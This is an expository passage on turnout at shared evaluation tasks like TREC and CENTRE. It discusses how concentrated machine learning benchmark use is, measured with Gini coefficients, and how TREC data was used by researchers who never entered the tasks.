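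TREC didn't repeat the track in 2019. Sakai and colleagues proposed making CENTRE part of NTCIR's next web search task, and the CLEF organizers planned to choose more popular systems and subjects. Moving CENTRE into an established task would be a useful test of why turnout had been low. If many of that task's regular participants also attempted the reproductions, the earlier format would be a likelier explanation than researchers' lack of interest.

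### Crowded benchmarks

A research field can have high turnout without being healthy. Many researchers may use a benchmark because reviewers recognize it and rivals have published scores on it, even if another test would suit the problem better.

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly machine learning papers use datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and benchmarks, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task, such as face recognition. With n datasets, where dataset i has xᵢ uses and the average is x̄, it is

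G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

G is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and 1 when they all use the same one. If papers on a task use five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, G is 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in natural language processing, where its estimated size depended on the details of the statistical model.

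Researchers kept making new datasets, but often didn't use them. In the median task, 62.5 percent of the datasets were made for that task, yet about 58 percent of dataset use involved data made for another task. Only 7.5 percent of image-generation papers used a dataset designed for that purpose. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

Turnout at a new task may also be low because researchers are working on the problem with a popular older benchmark, where a good score is worth more to them. Koch and colleagues' evidence about small fields is limited, though, because their measures are unreliable in small samples and they left out tasks with few papers.

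Some concentration is useful. Koch and colleagues point out that researchers need to work on the same benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good, and that some data are too expensive or private for most groups to collect. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* defends concentration more strongly, crediting freely shared, heavily used test sets with much of the field's success, including the deep learning revolution of the 2010s.

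Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, accept that this approach produced great achievements but argue that it also narrowed the field. As *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes their case, benchmarks reward methods that improve reliably with scale, and the safest choice for researchers who need record scores to publish is to make small improvements to proven methods. Other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. They may have faded partly because deep learning worked better, so their decline alone doesn't show that the field became too narrow.

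*AgentExpt* (2025), which catalogues the baselines and datasets in 108,825 papers, finds that the reuse rate for baselines has stayed above 70 percent in recent years. But a high reuse rate doesn't measure how concentrated reuse is, since it could come from a few very popular methods or from thousands that are each reused a few times.

### Use of the data by people who never entered

Turnout can also understate a task's influence, because anyone can use the data afterwards. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2010 economic assessment of TREC that NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International. Of the 93 US-based search researchers it surveyed, 91 had used TREC's test collections and 77 had attended its workshops, so at least 14 had used the data without attending.

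Many had used TREC's resources for purposes its organizers hadn't planned. Forty-four had used the collections for tasks that TREC didn't study, and 66 had applied its evaluation methods to other data. Thirteen had cited TREC papers in patent filings. A company that never submits a run, perhaps to keep its work secret, may therefore still benefit from the task.

The sample probably overstates how widely researchers used TREC, because those who had found it useful had more reason to answer. The same problem affects the study's financial estimate, because RTI based the benefits on researchers' estimates of what TREC's resources were worth to them. NIST quotes the result as $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for every dollar it and its partners invested.

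These figures also cover all of TREC, including its largest tracks, so crediting a four-team track with a share of the benefits requires evidence that people used that track's own data. Researchers kept using CoNLL's 2003 data for more than a decade, but a small task's dataset could just as easily go unused once the task ends.

Good attendance doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. TREC's Web track had between 17 and 30 groups every year from 1999 to 2004, but Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told RTI that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its document sets hadn't kept up with the sizes search companies used.
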